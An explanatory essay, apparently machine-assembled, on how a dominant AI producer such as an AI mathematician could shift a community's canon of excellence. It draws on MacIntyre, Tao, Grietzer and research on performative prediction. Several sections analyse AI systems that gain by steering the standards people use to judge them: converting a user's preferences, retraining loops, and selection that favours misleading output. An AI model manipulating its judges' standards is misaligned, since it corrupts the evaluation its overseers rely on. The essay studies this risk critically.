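# How a dominant AI producer could change a community's standards of excellence

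## What is a canon of excellence, and how could an AI change one?

A community's canon of excellence is made up of the works, criteria, judges and reputations it uses to tell good work from bad. Mathematicians, novelists and Go players, for example, all remember certain works as models, share criteria, trust some people's verdicts more than others', and give a difficult piece by a famous name more patience than a stranger's. Canons have always changed, usually because somebody did something new and others came to admire it. A dominant AI producer, meaning an AI system that makes a large share of the work a community sees or admires, could change a canon too, possibly without anybody intending it.

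Suppose an AI mathematician starts publishing theorems, with correct proofs and credit to earlier work. It never lies, lobbies editors or prize committees, or seizes money or computers. At first, mathematicians mostly keep the word "beautiful" for results with a short statement and one surprising idea behind them. The AI happens to be best at large classifications in which several hundred cases fit together without exception. These are excellent, so people build on them and lecturers put them into courses. Twenty years later, a mathematician compares two old theorems, one of each kind, and calls the classification more beautiful, though her teachers had chosen the other. The standard that mathematicians apply to the same work has drifted, even though nobody deceived or pressured her.

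The supposition is plausible. The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh has imagined a machine, Alephzero, that teaches itself high-school and college mathematics, and *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* discusses this thought experiment. In a later essay, *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Venkatesh expects mechanical reasoning to change "not only how we do mathematics, but what it is". Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, reports a test in which working mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had never posted online. Expert referees passed at least one AI solution for seven of the ten problems, and the public could already use the systems in May 2026.

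### Practices and their goods

"Practice" is used here in the technical sense that the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave it in *After Virtue* (1981). In *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an excerpt from the book, he defines a practice as a "coherent and complex form of socially established cooperative human activity" that has goods and standards of its own. People realise those goods in trying to meet the standards, which partly define the activity. The effort also extends people's powers and their conception of what the activity is for, so the definition itself includes change in a practice's ends. Chess and architecture are practices, but tic-tac-toe and bricklaying are not.

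MacIntyre illustrates the difference between external and internal goods with a clever seven-year-old who doesn't want to learn chess but badly wants candy. An adult offers the child fifty cents' worth of candy for playing once a week, and another fifty cents' worth for winning. While the child cares only about the candy, he has every reason to cheat if he can do so successfully. In time, one hopes, he comes to value things that only chess or a similar game can give, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. Cheating would then defeat his own purpose. The candy is an external good, as money, status and prestige are for adults. People can get external goods in many other ways, and one person's gain usually leaves less for others. The skill and imagination are internal goods, and achieving goods of this kind benefits everyone in the practice. MacIntyre writes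 that when Turner transformed the painting of the sea, he enriched the whole community of painters.

The AI mathematician in the example looks harmless under this division between internal and external goods. MacIntyre fears that institutions such as universities and chess clubs, which must deal in money and power, can corrupt the practices they house. But the imagined system takes no external goods and acts only through internal ones.

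MacIntyre adds that people can recognise internal goods only through experience of the practice, so anyone without that experience is not competent to judge them. Only mathematicians could therefore settle whether the mathematician or her teachers had the better eye for beauty. But by year twenty, mathematicians have learnt mathematics partly from the system's theorems.

### Obeying a standard and extending it

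Beginners have to submit to a practice's existing standards. According to MacIntyre, someone who starts listening to music and will not admit that they cannot judge it correctly will never learn to hear Bartók's last quartets. Yet the standards remain open to criticism, and practitioners who have mastered them go on to alter them. MacIntyre's example is portrait painting. In medieval pictures of saints, the face was an icon, and nobody asked whether it resembled the real Peter. Some Flemish and German painters of the fifteenth century made resemblance the aim. Rembrandt then painted naturalistic faces that were also icons, of a kind that earlier painters could not have conceived.

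A changed idea of beauty is therefore not by itself evidence of harm. On MacIntyre's account, the present corrects the past in a healthy tradition and stays open to correction itself, but a later stage need not be better, and traditions can degenerate. He has a theory of how to tell progress from degeneration, which matters when asking whether a canon has been improved or captured. Mathematics has a history of such changes. *Tacit knowledge and partial automation in mathematics*, a talk abstract from the Fields Institute, describes how judgments of the value of mathematical work have shifted over time and between groups of mathematicians, with debates over whether some kinds of proof are better than others.

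### What mathematicians mean by good mathematics

Tao's *What is good mathematics?* (2007) gives the fullest short account of a working canon. It lists twenty-one things that the phrase can mean, among them good problem-solving, good exposition, good taste, rigour, depth and usefulness. One entry is beauty, illustrated by the identities of Ramanujan and results that are "easy (and pretty) to state but not to prove". Elegance, which Tao describes as getting a difficult result with a minimum of effort, is a separate entry. Mathematicians disagree on how to weigh the entries, most of which Tao calls "somewhat subjective", with rigour as the notable exception. The weights could therefore shift a great deal while every item stayed on the list, and the imagined case requires only such a shift.

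Tao thinks the weights should depend on the state of the field, and that its members should keep debating and updating what counts as good. A young field may need bold conjectures, while a mature one may need someone to tidy up. He says a field can go wrong by becoming ornate and refining its results for their own sake, or by revering its classic results and producing ever shorter proofs of them but nothing new. Such fields look busy for a while and then lose young mathematicians. He says contact with other fields and with "multiple cultures of 'good mathematics'" usually rescues them.

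Tao thinks the best mathematics also has a quality that no single entry captures, which is that it belongs to a larger story that goes on to generate more good mathematics of many types. His example is Szemerédi's theorem, which says that any set of whole numbers with positive density (roughly, one that contains some fixed share of them all) must contain evenly spaced runs of every finite length. Szemerédi's proof was so intricate that few could follow it easily, but the regularity lemma, a tool he built for it, turned out to have many unexpected uses in the study of graphs. Furstenberg then proved the theorem again using ergodic theory, the study of how dynamical systems behave in the long run. Two more proofs followed, one using hypergraphs and one using Fourier analysis. Ideas from several of these lines helped Ben Green and Tao prove that the prime numbers contain evenly spaced runs of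 every length. Much of what made Szemerédi's proof good therefore lay in work that other people did afterwards.

### Four parts of a canon and four routes into it

A canon has four parts that an AI's activity could reach, each mainly by its own route.

| Part of the canon | In mathematics | Route by which an AI could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars: the works people remember and use as models | Ramanujan's identities; Furstenberg's proof | Examples: it supplies much of the work that people see |
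| Criteria: the qualities people look for, and their weights | Rigour, depth, elegance, beauty | Teaching: it explains good work to beginners and corrects theirs |
| Judges: the people whose verdicts count | Editors, referees, prize committees | Judging: it reviews, ranks or selects new work |
| Reputations: the standing that earns attention and trust | Named theorems, famous authors and schools | Reputation: its record of success leads people to defer to it |

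The parts of a canon depend on one another. A referee judges a new paper against a reference class, the earlier works that come to mind for comparison, and these come from the exemplar pool. Criteria are passed on through teaching. For example, the course that *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes gives students Tao's list to show that rigour is only one element of good mathematics. Reputation determines which papers get a careful reading.

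Reputation is the part of a canon that an AI seems least certain to enter. Mathematicians attach names to truths that do not need them (Noether's theorem, Hilbert space), and Ali Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, argues that the names tie a reproducible result to a remembered person or school. An AI-generated theorem can have a valid proof but no such lineage, because its origins are spread across mathematicians, models and libraries of formal proofs. Machine work might therefore never earn the standing that great human work does. Alternatively, the system as a whole might receive that standing, which would concentrate it more than any human name has.

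### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Peli Grietzer (2026) has proposed a design that resembles the imagined AI mathematician. In *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient, he argues that AI systems should not pursue goals in the usual sense of ranking outcomes and picking whatever action leads to the best one. He thinks human life at its best mostly follows a different pattern, which he describes as "promote x x-ingly". A person devoted to kindness tries to bring about more kindness in the world by acting kindly, and a mathematician tries to make mathematics flourish by doing excellent mathematics.

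Grietzer takes Tao's essay as his main evidence that this shape is real. One could split Tao's account in two, into a list of valuable results and a theory of which results lead to more of them, and then treat the second as a means to the first. Grietzer considers that split artificial. Tao himself treats the tendency of good mathematics to beget good mathematics as a sign that the many separate qualities belong to a single one. (The formula works only for qualities that spread in this way, a condition that bears on what such an agent would gain by changing the standard.)

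The idea is attractive for AI safety because a goal-driven system pursuing as much good mathematics as possible might take over the planet's computers to get it. A system that promotes mathematics mathematically would, Grietzer writes, aim to influence the future only by contributing excellent work to the process by which mathematics spreads excellence. He acknowledges that the boundary is not sharp. A mathematician who takes the bus to her office is arguably doing something for mathematics, which raises the question of whether an AI that searches the web, or one that "harvests Earth for compute", is doing the same. He expects that a good answer exists and calls the prospects "good, but not simple".

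Grietzer explains why we should trust the process by comparing two scientific communities. In one, scientists spread what they believe to be true by submitting research. In the other, they also use propaganda, bribery and threats, because they want the truth to prevail and these methods work. He cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's prediction that scientists bent on maximising truth would end up in the second community. The first does better because its members try to influence the field only through work that others are free to ignore. Grietzer calls attempted excellence a "filter" on attempts to shape the future.

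Grietzer likens the result to natural selection. Mathematicians attempt many different things. Their colleagues read, use and teach some of the results and forget the rest. What survives shapes what the next generation attempts. The practice as a whole does the selecting, rather than any one person's theory of where mathematics should go, and Grietzer regards the practice as wiser than any of its members. He means the comparison only in the broadest sense, because mathematicians, unlike a climate or a predator, have ideals about what ought to survive and revise those ideals as they go. He also grants that some bad work spreads well.

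A reader of the essay's newsletter edition, *the reasonable effectiveness of virtue*, objected that Grietzer never says what a machine's own kind of excellence would be, or why it should converge with the human kind. The objection has force even for a system that does superb mathematics by every current criterion, because there are twenty-one criteria and no agreed way to weight them, so two superb producers can excel at different things.

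### Why the filter moves

The filter that is supposed to keep such an AI safe consists of earlier contributions. Referees learn what a deep result looks like by reading deep results, and textbooks contain the theorems that survived, in the form that later authors gave them. So whoever supplies most of the contributions also supplies most of the filter, which then suits their next contributions a little better.

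As a hypothetical example, suppose that each year a field replaces a random twentieth of the works it holds up as models, and that an AI made four in five of the new ones. The AI's share of the pool rises from nothing to 4 per cent in the first year, then by a smaller amount each year, reaching 51 per cent after twenty years. This happens without any favouritism towards the AI, because judges admit its work in proportion to its share of the good work on offer. How far people's judgements follow the pool is an empirical question.

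By Tao's larger criterion, a result is good partly because of the later work it leads to. If that is right, an AI producer that writes most of the later mathematics also determines which earlier results turn out to have been good. It does this by choosing which ones to build on, so a human theorem that it never builds on looks like a dead end in hindsight.

People have changed standards in these ways before. Turner changed what painters admired, and nobody calls that a malfunction. But Turner had rivals, and the painters who learnt from him also learnt from others and could reject his example. Tao's remedy for an unbalanced field is contact with fields that have different tastes. A single system working in number theory, topology and combinatorics would bring much the same strengths to all three, so a neighbouring field that once corrected the imbalance might have drifted in the same direction.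 This is an inference from Tao's account, and it depends on how similar the system's work is across fields.

Tao's recent essay gives the best reason not to worry. A proof enters the canon only after people verify it, explain it, digest it, accept it, and finally restate it in textbooks in its natural form. He calls this last stage canonicalization, and thinks it is both the most valuable stage and the least open to optimisation by AI, because it needs broad and slow deliberation among people. If he is right, people will still decide what enters the canon. Their slowness protects it well against a flood of bad proofs, but less well against a change in the people who deliberate. Within twenty years, students raised on the system's theorems could be writing the textbooks.

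Grietzer holds that sincere attempts at excellence produce a succession of norms, which partly defines the ultimate norms of a practice. He could therefore reply that the standard of year twenty may simply be what mathematical beauty has become, and that older standards are no basis for rejecting it. This may be true of some changes. But the view favors whoever makes most of the attempts, and it is in tension with Tao's warning that a field's own consensus can unbalance the field if nobody notices in time.

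Approval at every step doesn't settle the matter either. Mathematicians in the first year judge the system's papers by their own standard and are right to admire them. Mathematicians in the second year judge just as honestly, by a standard that has shifted very slightly. This can go on for twenty years without a single bad decision, and the first group might still have rejected the last group's standard if asked.

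The system only has to be productive and good, and somewhat better at some kinds of mathematics than at others. It doesn't have to deceive anyone or want the standard to change. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Johan Commelin, Mateja Jamnik and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect for the whole technology with the phrase "Means reshape ends". They expect that automating parts of arguments will change which problems mathematicians pursue and which forms of proof they value. They also worry about developers' commercial interests, but the effect would remain without them. A rule that forbids an AI to lie, lobby or grab resources would not prevent this effect. Neither would an instruction to influence mathematics only through excellent mathematics, since the AI in the example obeyed that instruction for twenty years.

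## Why would an AI that wants only to excel gain from changing the standard?

The imagined AI mathematician shifted a standard without trying to, but it could also benefit from the shift. An agent that wants only to produce excellent work can score higher if its work improves, or if the community comes to care more about what the work is already good at.

### Two qualities and one weight

Suppose a community judges work on two qualities, A and B, each marked out of ten. In mathematics, A might be the completeness of a large classification and B the surprise of a short argument. The community gives A a weight w between 0 and 1, and gives B the rest:

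Score = wA + (1 − w)B

The AI's work has A = 9 and B = 5. Human work has A = 6 and B = 8.

| Weight on A | AI's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.4 | 6.8 |

When the community's weight on A is 0.4, humans lead by 0.6. If the AI raises its weaker score, B, from 5 to 5.5, it gains 0.3, which halves the gap. If the weight on A rises to 0.5 instead, the AI gains 0.4 and the humans lose 0.2, so the two are level although nobody's work has changed.

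The formula can also be written as B + w(A − B), so raising w by one unit changes a producer's score by A − B. That change is +4 for the AI and −2 for the humans, who would gain if w fell. A producer that is equally good at both qualities gains nothing from any shift. With more than two qualities, moving a unit of weight from one to another changes the score by the producer's mark on the second minus its mark on the first. Under Tao's list of twenty-one qualities, an AI would therefore gain most if weight moved from the quality it is worst at to the one it is best at.

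Shifting the weight w toward A also raises the score of everything the AI has already published, which better new work cannot do. The shift also changes which quality the AI gains more from improving. One more point of A adds w to the score, and one more point of B adds 1 − w. When w is below 0.5, equal effort therefore raises the score more if it goes into B, so the AI has a reason to improve where it is weaker. Above 0.5, it gains more by working on A. Specialising in A then widens A − B, so the next shift in the weight raises its score by more.

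The arithmetic leaves out how hard each change is to make. A mathematician who writes three papers a year can hardly change a whole community's weight by 0.1, so she is better off improving B. The comparison matters only for a producer big enough to change the weight.

Pressure to change the standard could come from three sources. An AI agent might work out that it would benefit from a change and plan for it. Training might reward behaviour that changes the standard, even if the AI has no plan to do so. Or a market or community might choose among several AI systems and keep the ones that happened to change the standard.

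### An agent that plans for it

The usual mathematical model of an agent uses one fixed reward function to score every step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a model in which a person's reward function can change over time, including through the AI's actions. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob starts out hating them, so he scores the first showing at −100. But that showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If the AI plans over three or more steps to maximize the sum of Bob's scores, each given at the time of the showing, it does best by converting him.

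Their first theorem generalises the example. It assumes two possible reward functions and a one-way switch between them that the AI can trigger. If the best long-run average reward after the switch beats the best one without it by some margin, then for a long enough planning horizon every optimal policy influences the person. In the example of the two qualities, suppose the AI loses one point of score by spending a project on advocacy by example, which shifts the weight from 0.4 to 0.5. It then gains 0.4 on every later project and is ahead by the third. The theorem proves that an incentive exists in a stylised model, but not whether any real system would find it.

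*Performative Power* (2022) distinguishes learning, in which a firm does as well as it can on past data, from steering, in which it pushes people towards data that it prefers. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares this to the difference between a price taker and a price maker. Only a firm with power over its users can gain by changing current conditions; other firms can only adapt to them. In a simple model that the survey describes, a monopoly has the most power, and even two firms have none if they offer perfect substitutes.

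That last result is less reassuring for a canon of excellence. In the model, users can leave for a rival. But if two AI systems both scored 9 on A and 5 on B, each would gain four points per unit of weight moved from B to A, while human work would lose two. Readers who switched between them would face the same pressure toward A. Competition would help if the rivals had different strengths.

### Training that rewards it without a plan

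Developers often retrain a system on fresh data that its earlier output may have shaped. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard mathematical treatment of this effect. It defines a performative prediction as one that changes what it predicts, and gives the example of a coin whose bias leans towards the forecast.

Suppose a coin would land heads 70 per cent of the time if left alone, but a forecast above or below 50 per cent moves that chance in the same direction by a fifth of the difference. A forecaster trained on old data predicts 70 per cent, which pushes the coin to 74. Repeated retraining brings both the forecast and the coin to 75 per cent, where the forecast is accurate and further retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point. But a forecaster that minimised its error while accounting for its own effect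 on the coin would predict 83 per cent. The coin would then land heads 77 per cent of the time, so the forecast would be wrong, but its average squared error would be lower (0.183 against 0.188) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

The move from 70 to 75 happens without any plan, through honest retraining on a community that the AI has already influenced. Only the further move to 83 requires the AI to steer the standard deliberately.

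Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point when the world responds weakly enough to the model. The data's sensitivity to the model, ε, must be below γ/β, where γ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum and β how fast its slope can change. Without these conditions, retraining can fail to settle. A second theorem shows that a stable point is at most 2Lε/γ from the best steering point, the one a deliberate strategist would choose, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. When the world's response is weak, unplanned retraining therefore ends up close to where the strategist would have gone, though in the coin example both also end up close to where they started.

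A community's judgments already serve as training data. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and trained a model called Scientific Judge to pick the more cited paper in each pair. Training raised the accuracy of their 30-billion-parameter version from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent, and it reached 83.1 per cent on papers published after its training data ended. They then used the judge to reward a second model, Scientific Thinker, for proposing research ideas.

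The citation counts were fixed before training, so Scientific Thinker could not gain by changing what scientists cite. But Tong and colleagues formally define a paper's impact as its expected citations summed over all future years. A system that maximised that quantity would gain from shifting a field's interests towards its own ideas. Even in the practical version, the system's influence on citations would affect later training if developers repeated the process with newer citation counts after its ideas had been published and cited.

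### Selection among AI systems

The third source can act on systems that neither plan nor care about the future. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a news recommender may change its readers. An incentive to cause such a shift is present if the shift would improve the algorithm's performance. The incentive is hidden if the algorithm behaves as though it were absent, and revealed if the algorithm would learn to act on it with enough capacity and training.

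In one small test of this, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. The researchers set the agent to value only the current round, so it should defect, and agents with ordinary training almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, agents often learned to cooperate with their future selves, even though each learner still valued only the current round, because those that happened to cooperate had higher scores at selection time and were copied.

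Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender. Selection made predictions accurate sooner and made readers' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only above 60 per cent accuracy, which suggests that weak systems could not exploit the chance to shift readers' interests. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment measures how much selection adds to it, not how easily real readers change.

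Markets also select for approval. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models on whichever of two messages a simulated audience preferred, in sales, elections and social media. The models won more approval, but in nine cases out of ten their output also became more misleading or harmful by the study's measures. For one model, a 7.5-point gain in its win rate on social media came with a rise in disinformation from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. Instructions to stay truthful did not prevent this. The simulated audience's standards never changed, so the result is evidence only that selecting for approval can favour behaviour nobody asked for. If a community's standards can change, selection could also favour changing them in ways that earn more approval.

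In the two-quality example, suppose ten AI systems publish slightly different kinds of work, and some happen to produce work that makes readers value A more. Readers' scores for those systems rise, users choose them, and developers copy what worked. AI judges that favour their own output would add to the effect. After several rounds, the surviving systems look as though somebody had designed them to increase the weight readers give A.

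### Does Grietzer's rule remove the incentive?

Grietzer's proposal of an agent that promotes mathematics mathematically seems to avoid the problem, since such an agent accepts only excellent work as a means. The proposal depends on what he calls the material efficacy condition, which requires that the most excellent thing one can do as mathematics also be roughly the best for producing excellent mathematics in future. He allows for odd exceptions. If a billionaire promised mathematics 100 billion dollars if the mathematician Jacob Lurie did some long division by hand, the long division would do more for the field than a theorem. He thinks that in ordinary circumstances the most excellent work is also the best for producing excellent work later, and that a practice in which this was not so could not support an idea of excellence at all.

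For virtues such as kindness and honesty, Grietzer adds a decision rule, which he presents as a first pass. If x is the quality that the agent cares about, the agent picks the act with the highest value of

f(x of this act) + g(expected total x of the agent's future acts)

Both functions have an upper limit, and g's is lower. The agent will accept a slightly less kind act for a large gain in future kindness, but it will refuse to be cruel today for any amount of kindness later. The rule extends to mathematics, with mathematical excellence as x.

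Suppose the AI is choosing its next large project. One option would earn its usual marks of 9 and 5, and the other a more lopsided 9.6 and 4.6. At a weight of 0.4 both score 6.6, but the second would impress the community enough to raise the weight to 0.5. The AI expects to complete twenty more projects afterwards, all with its usual marks. Those projects will total 132 points if the weight stays at 0.4 and 140 if it rises to 0.5.

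The first term of the rule is the same for both projects, so the choice depends on the second, which is higher for the project that moves the standard. A tight limit on g weakens this preference but does not reverse it. If g counts each future point as a hundredth of a present one, the AI would give up as much as 0.08 of a point of present quality to shift the standard. The rule therefore prevents large sacrifices of quality, as Grietzer intended. But it still lets the AI continually and slightly favour projects that move the standard when all the options are excellent, which is the more realistic way to change a canon. The preference would disappear if g were completely flat, but then the AI would no longer care about making future mathematics better either.

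The efficacy condition does not remove the incentive to change the standard, because a moving standard makes the condition easier to satisfy. The lopsided project counts as promoting future excellence by eight points, even though the twenty later projects are identical in both cases. The condition can be met either because later work is better or because the community judges it more kindly.

In a note, Grietzer suggests a richer version in which the agent also counts everyone else's future excellence. Each unit of weight adds four points to an AI project and takes two from a human project, so the total falls if the AI makes less than a third of the work and rises if it makes more. The extra term would therefore restrain the AI while it is a small producer, but stop restraining it just as it becomes a dominant one.

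Grietzer could again reply that whatever standard excellent work produces is what excellence has become. The AI would then have no reason to avoid tilting the standard, and the mathematicians would have no way to object.

His suggestions for training have a similar gap. He proposes that developers could base a new reward model on a successfully trained model, adopt it if human experts judged that it captured the quality better than the old one, and repeat the process. The experts are the only outside check, and they may have learnt their standards from the model's earlier work.

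### Today's standard or tomorrow's

The problem in the example arises because future work is measured by a standard that the AI's choice of project has changed. Measured at the old weight of 0.4, the twenty later projects total 132 whichever project the AI picks, so the incentive disappears. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose standard counts, four of which bear directly on this case.

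| Standard that scores the later work | Gain per project if the weight moves from 0.4 to 0.5 | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | None | It keeps today's mistakes |
| The one in force when each work appears | 0.4 for later work | It pays for influence that people did not want |
| The final one, applied to all work | 0.4, for earlier work too | It ignores everybody's earlier objections |
| The one people would have reached without the AI | None | Nobody can observe it, and it excludes improvements that the AI might bring |

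Holding an AI to today's standard could discourage better work, even if it looks like the safest choice. A painter held to the standards of a medieval icon workshop would have had no reason to attempt what Rembrandt did. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues more generally that systems tied to people's historical preferences become steadily more misaligned as those preferences change. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns a patient's preferences at the outset, when he endorses unhealthy habits of thought, and goes on encouraging those habits.

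A fixed standard doesn't prevent influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into the life that changes his mind. Krueger and colleagues note that hiding an incentive from a learner doesn't prohibit the behaviour, which can still occur by accident. An AI that always scored itself at 0.4 would still fill the exemplar pool with work strong in A.

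If developers updated the standard every year to keep it from getting far out of date, each update would record the community's preferences at that time, including those the AI had helped to form. This would bring back the loop that moved the coin from 70 to 75.

Judging the AI by tomorrow's standard has one merit: people often learn what is good by living with it, so a later verdict can be better informed. The problem is that the AI chooses, in part, what tomorrow's standard will be. Carroll and colleagues also consider requiring the AI's behaviour to be better than doing nothing by every standard the person could come to hold. Raising B from 5 to 5.5 would easily pass. In their harder examples, though, doing nothing is the only policy that passes, and they conclude that there may be no neat solution.

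*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats alignment as the problem of governing how preferences change over time, instead of finding the right fixed set of preferences. It aims to keep people's values coherent and to ensure that people endorse the changes on reflection. In the psychological research it reviews, making a choice changes what people prefer mainly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. This suggests that a canon is easiest to change where people are unsure of their standards, and few mathematicians could say how much weight they give to elegance.

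### Short-sightedness, fertility and human masters

Short-sightedness gives real protection against planned influence, because a shift in the weight benefits the AI only later, but it gives poor protection against the other two sources. If Bob's AI looks only one step ahead, it has no reason to convert him, and at a weight of 0.4 it would sensibly work on B. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now and loses trust later, so the harm is visible only over a longer horizon. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, selection brought back far-sighted behaviour in learners that were individually short-sighted. Even without selection, one simple short-sighted method kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five, because it credited its current move with the rewards of its previous one.

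A better reply is that good standards are hard to fake. On Tao's account, good mathematics leads to more good mathematics of other kinds, so a field that came to admire work that led nowhere would eventually stop producing good mathematics, and people would notice. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) now gives this hope some mathematical support. It considers predictions whose outcomes depend partly on the model's own influence and partly on something independent of it, such as the intrinsic quality of a video. It proves that suitably controlled retraining converges to the ranking given by the independent part, even when the model's influence is much stronger. If clicks depend 90 per cent on display position and 10 per cent on quality, such retraining still eventually ranks videos by quality. In a version of the result that fits these figures, the error shrinks by about a tenth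 in each round, so it halves in about seven rounds.

The result weakens when influence is uneven. Suppose that works strong in A and works strong in B have the same underlying quality, but the model's predictions feed back only into judgements of the A works, at a strength of 0.5. By Hardt's formula, plain retraining then settles on a value for the A works that is twice as high as for the B works. One would expect a producer that is much better at A to have this kind of uneven influence. The theorems also assume that part of the outcome is independent of the model, and when that part drifts, retraining follows it.

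The reply has a more basic limit, which is that A and B are both good qualities. Classifications and surprising short proofs both lead to further mathematics, so we can use fertility to identify a worthless quality, but it may not help us decide how much weight to give each of two good ones. Grietzer concedes in a note that more than one property might satisfy his conditions for excellence, which is the whole problem in the two-quality example, but he does not pursue it.

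The last reply, that human masters have the same incentive, is correct. The humans in the example gain 0.2 whenever the weight on A falls by 0.1, and a famous mathematician whose strength is short proofs has a reason to teach that short proofs are best. Human masters have always had this incentive, and canons have survived it.

The difference is partly scale, since one master supplies a small part of what colleagues read. It matters more that copies of the AI share the same strengths, and so gain from the same changes in the standard. Suppose a hundred mathematicians have equal influence, and for each unit of weight moved from one quality to another, half gain two points and half lose two, so the group gains nothing overall. A hundred copies of the AI would each gain four from the same shift. It is harder to judge whether the AI's strengths would last. Masters retire and their students rebel,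 whereas an AI's strengths could pass from one version to the next for as long as developers train in similar ways. But developers replace models far more often than universities replace professors, and a new version might have very different strengths. One that scored 9 on both qualities would gain nothing from any shift in the weight between them.

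## What happens when AI makes most of the work that people compare?

An AI can change a community's standards most directly by supplying the examples that people use for comparison. If an AI made many of those examples, a judge can reach a different verdict on a work while reasoning exactly as before.

### How examples become a standard

Someone who sees many members of a category forms a sense of the typical member, called a prototype, and judges new members against it. Most people, for example, consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. The prototype depends on the mix of examples a person has seen, so a reader whose last hundred novels had short chapters will find long chapters unusual, and perhaps slow.

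Familiarity affects liking more directly. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, even when they don't remember seeing them, which psychologists call the "mere exposure effect". The usual explanation is that familiar things are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a merit of the thing itself. *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, a review of the evidence, reports that people reliably evaluate things more favourably when they are easier to process, and even rely on that ease when judging whether a statement is true.

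People also copy what is common. A new author who doesn't know how long an abstract should be will make it about as long as everyone else's. If newcomers adopt the majority habit at a rate higher than its share of papers, a habit found in 60 per cent of papers can spread to nearly all of them. A prolific AI could make its own habit the majority habit, which could then spread even if nobody thought it was better.

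### Does seeing a work more often make people like it?

Cutting (2003), a psychologist at Cornell University, tested whether familiarity affects people's preferences within a real canon, French Impressionism. He took 66 pictures that Gustave Caillebotte had collected or painted, and paired each with a similar picture by the same artist. He and an assistant found 4,232 reproductions of these 132 pictures in 980 books in Cornell's libraries. When students chose the picture they liked better in each of the 51 colour pairs, they picked the more widely published one 57 per cent of the time, although they recognised fewer than 3 per cent of the pictures. Children aged six to nine, who had seen little Impressionist art, showed no such preference. Students' ratings of how typical each picture was of Impressionism did not predict their preferences either, which suggests that familiarity mattered rather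 than typicality.

To test whether publishers simply reproduce the better pictures, Cutting changed what students saw. At the start of 21 lectures in a course on perception, he showed slides for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term, he showed the rarer picture of each pair four times and the better-known one once. When 116 of the students later chose between them, they picked the better-known picture only 48 per cent of the time. Three extra viewings had apparently cancelled the advantage of years of reproduction, although the comparison is with a different class two years earlier. Cutting concluded that exposure helps to maintain a canon. He assumes that the works in it deserve their place, but thinks many works outside it are equally good.

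But all the paintings he used were by admired artists. *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, 2013) tested whether exposure would also make people like bad paintings more. The study used landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter whom critics despise. According to a University of Leeds press release, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, more than 100 students took part. One group saw some pictures once and others four or five times during classes, while a control group saw none. Both groups then rated all the pictures. Exposure lowered students' liking for Kinkade's paintings but not for Millais's.

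The two results are compatible. Exposure may lead people to prefer a work to others of similar quality, while also giving them time to notice the faults of a bad one. If so, readers exposed to many bad AI novels would not come to love bad novels. But the imagined AI mathematician's classifications are excellent, which makes them more like Cutting's neglected Impressionists than Kinkade's landscapes. Exposure might still lead people to prefer them to equally good alternatives.

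In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) propose repeated exposure as a rough test of quality: people should come to like bad art less. Another difficulty is that this test cannot distinguish discovering that work is good from merely getting used to it. The researchers report that, while looking for more bad art for a follow-up, they considered the painter Armen Eloyan but dropped him because his pictures grew on them. They may have discovered that he was good, or they may merely have got used to his manner.

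Neither experiment tested practitioners judging work in their own field. Experts have reasons for their judgments as well as preferences, so a few two-second glimpses might not sway them. But they also see their field's exemplars for decades rather than one term, so exposure might still influence them.

### What a source that never adapts can do

A small model shows how a steady supply of examples could move a standard over time. Put the community's standard, r, on a scale on which 0 is where human work stood before the AI arrived and 1 is where the AI's work sits. The scale might measure, say, a taste for complete classifications over short surprising proofs. In each round, the community keeps four-fifths of its old standard and takes the other fifth from the work it has just seen, of which the AI made 30 per cent and humans 70 per cent:

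r′ = 0.8r + 0.2(0.3a + 0.7h)

The AI's work stays at a = 1. Human work, h, and the standard both start at 0.

If human authors never imitate, r rises to 0.3 and stays there, so the standard reflects only the AI's share of the work. But most practitioners want to meet the standard of their field. If human work moves a tenth of the way towards r in each round, r approaches 1, and the remaining gap halves about every 32 rounds.

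| Round | Standard if humans never imitate | Standard if humans imitate | Human work if humans imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 64 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

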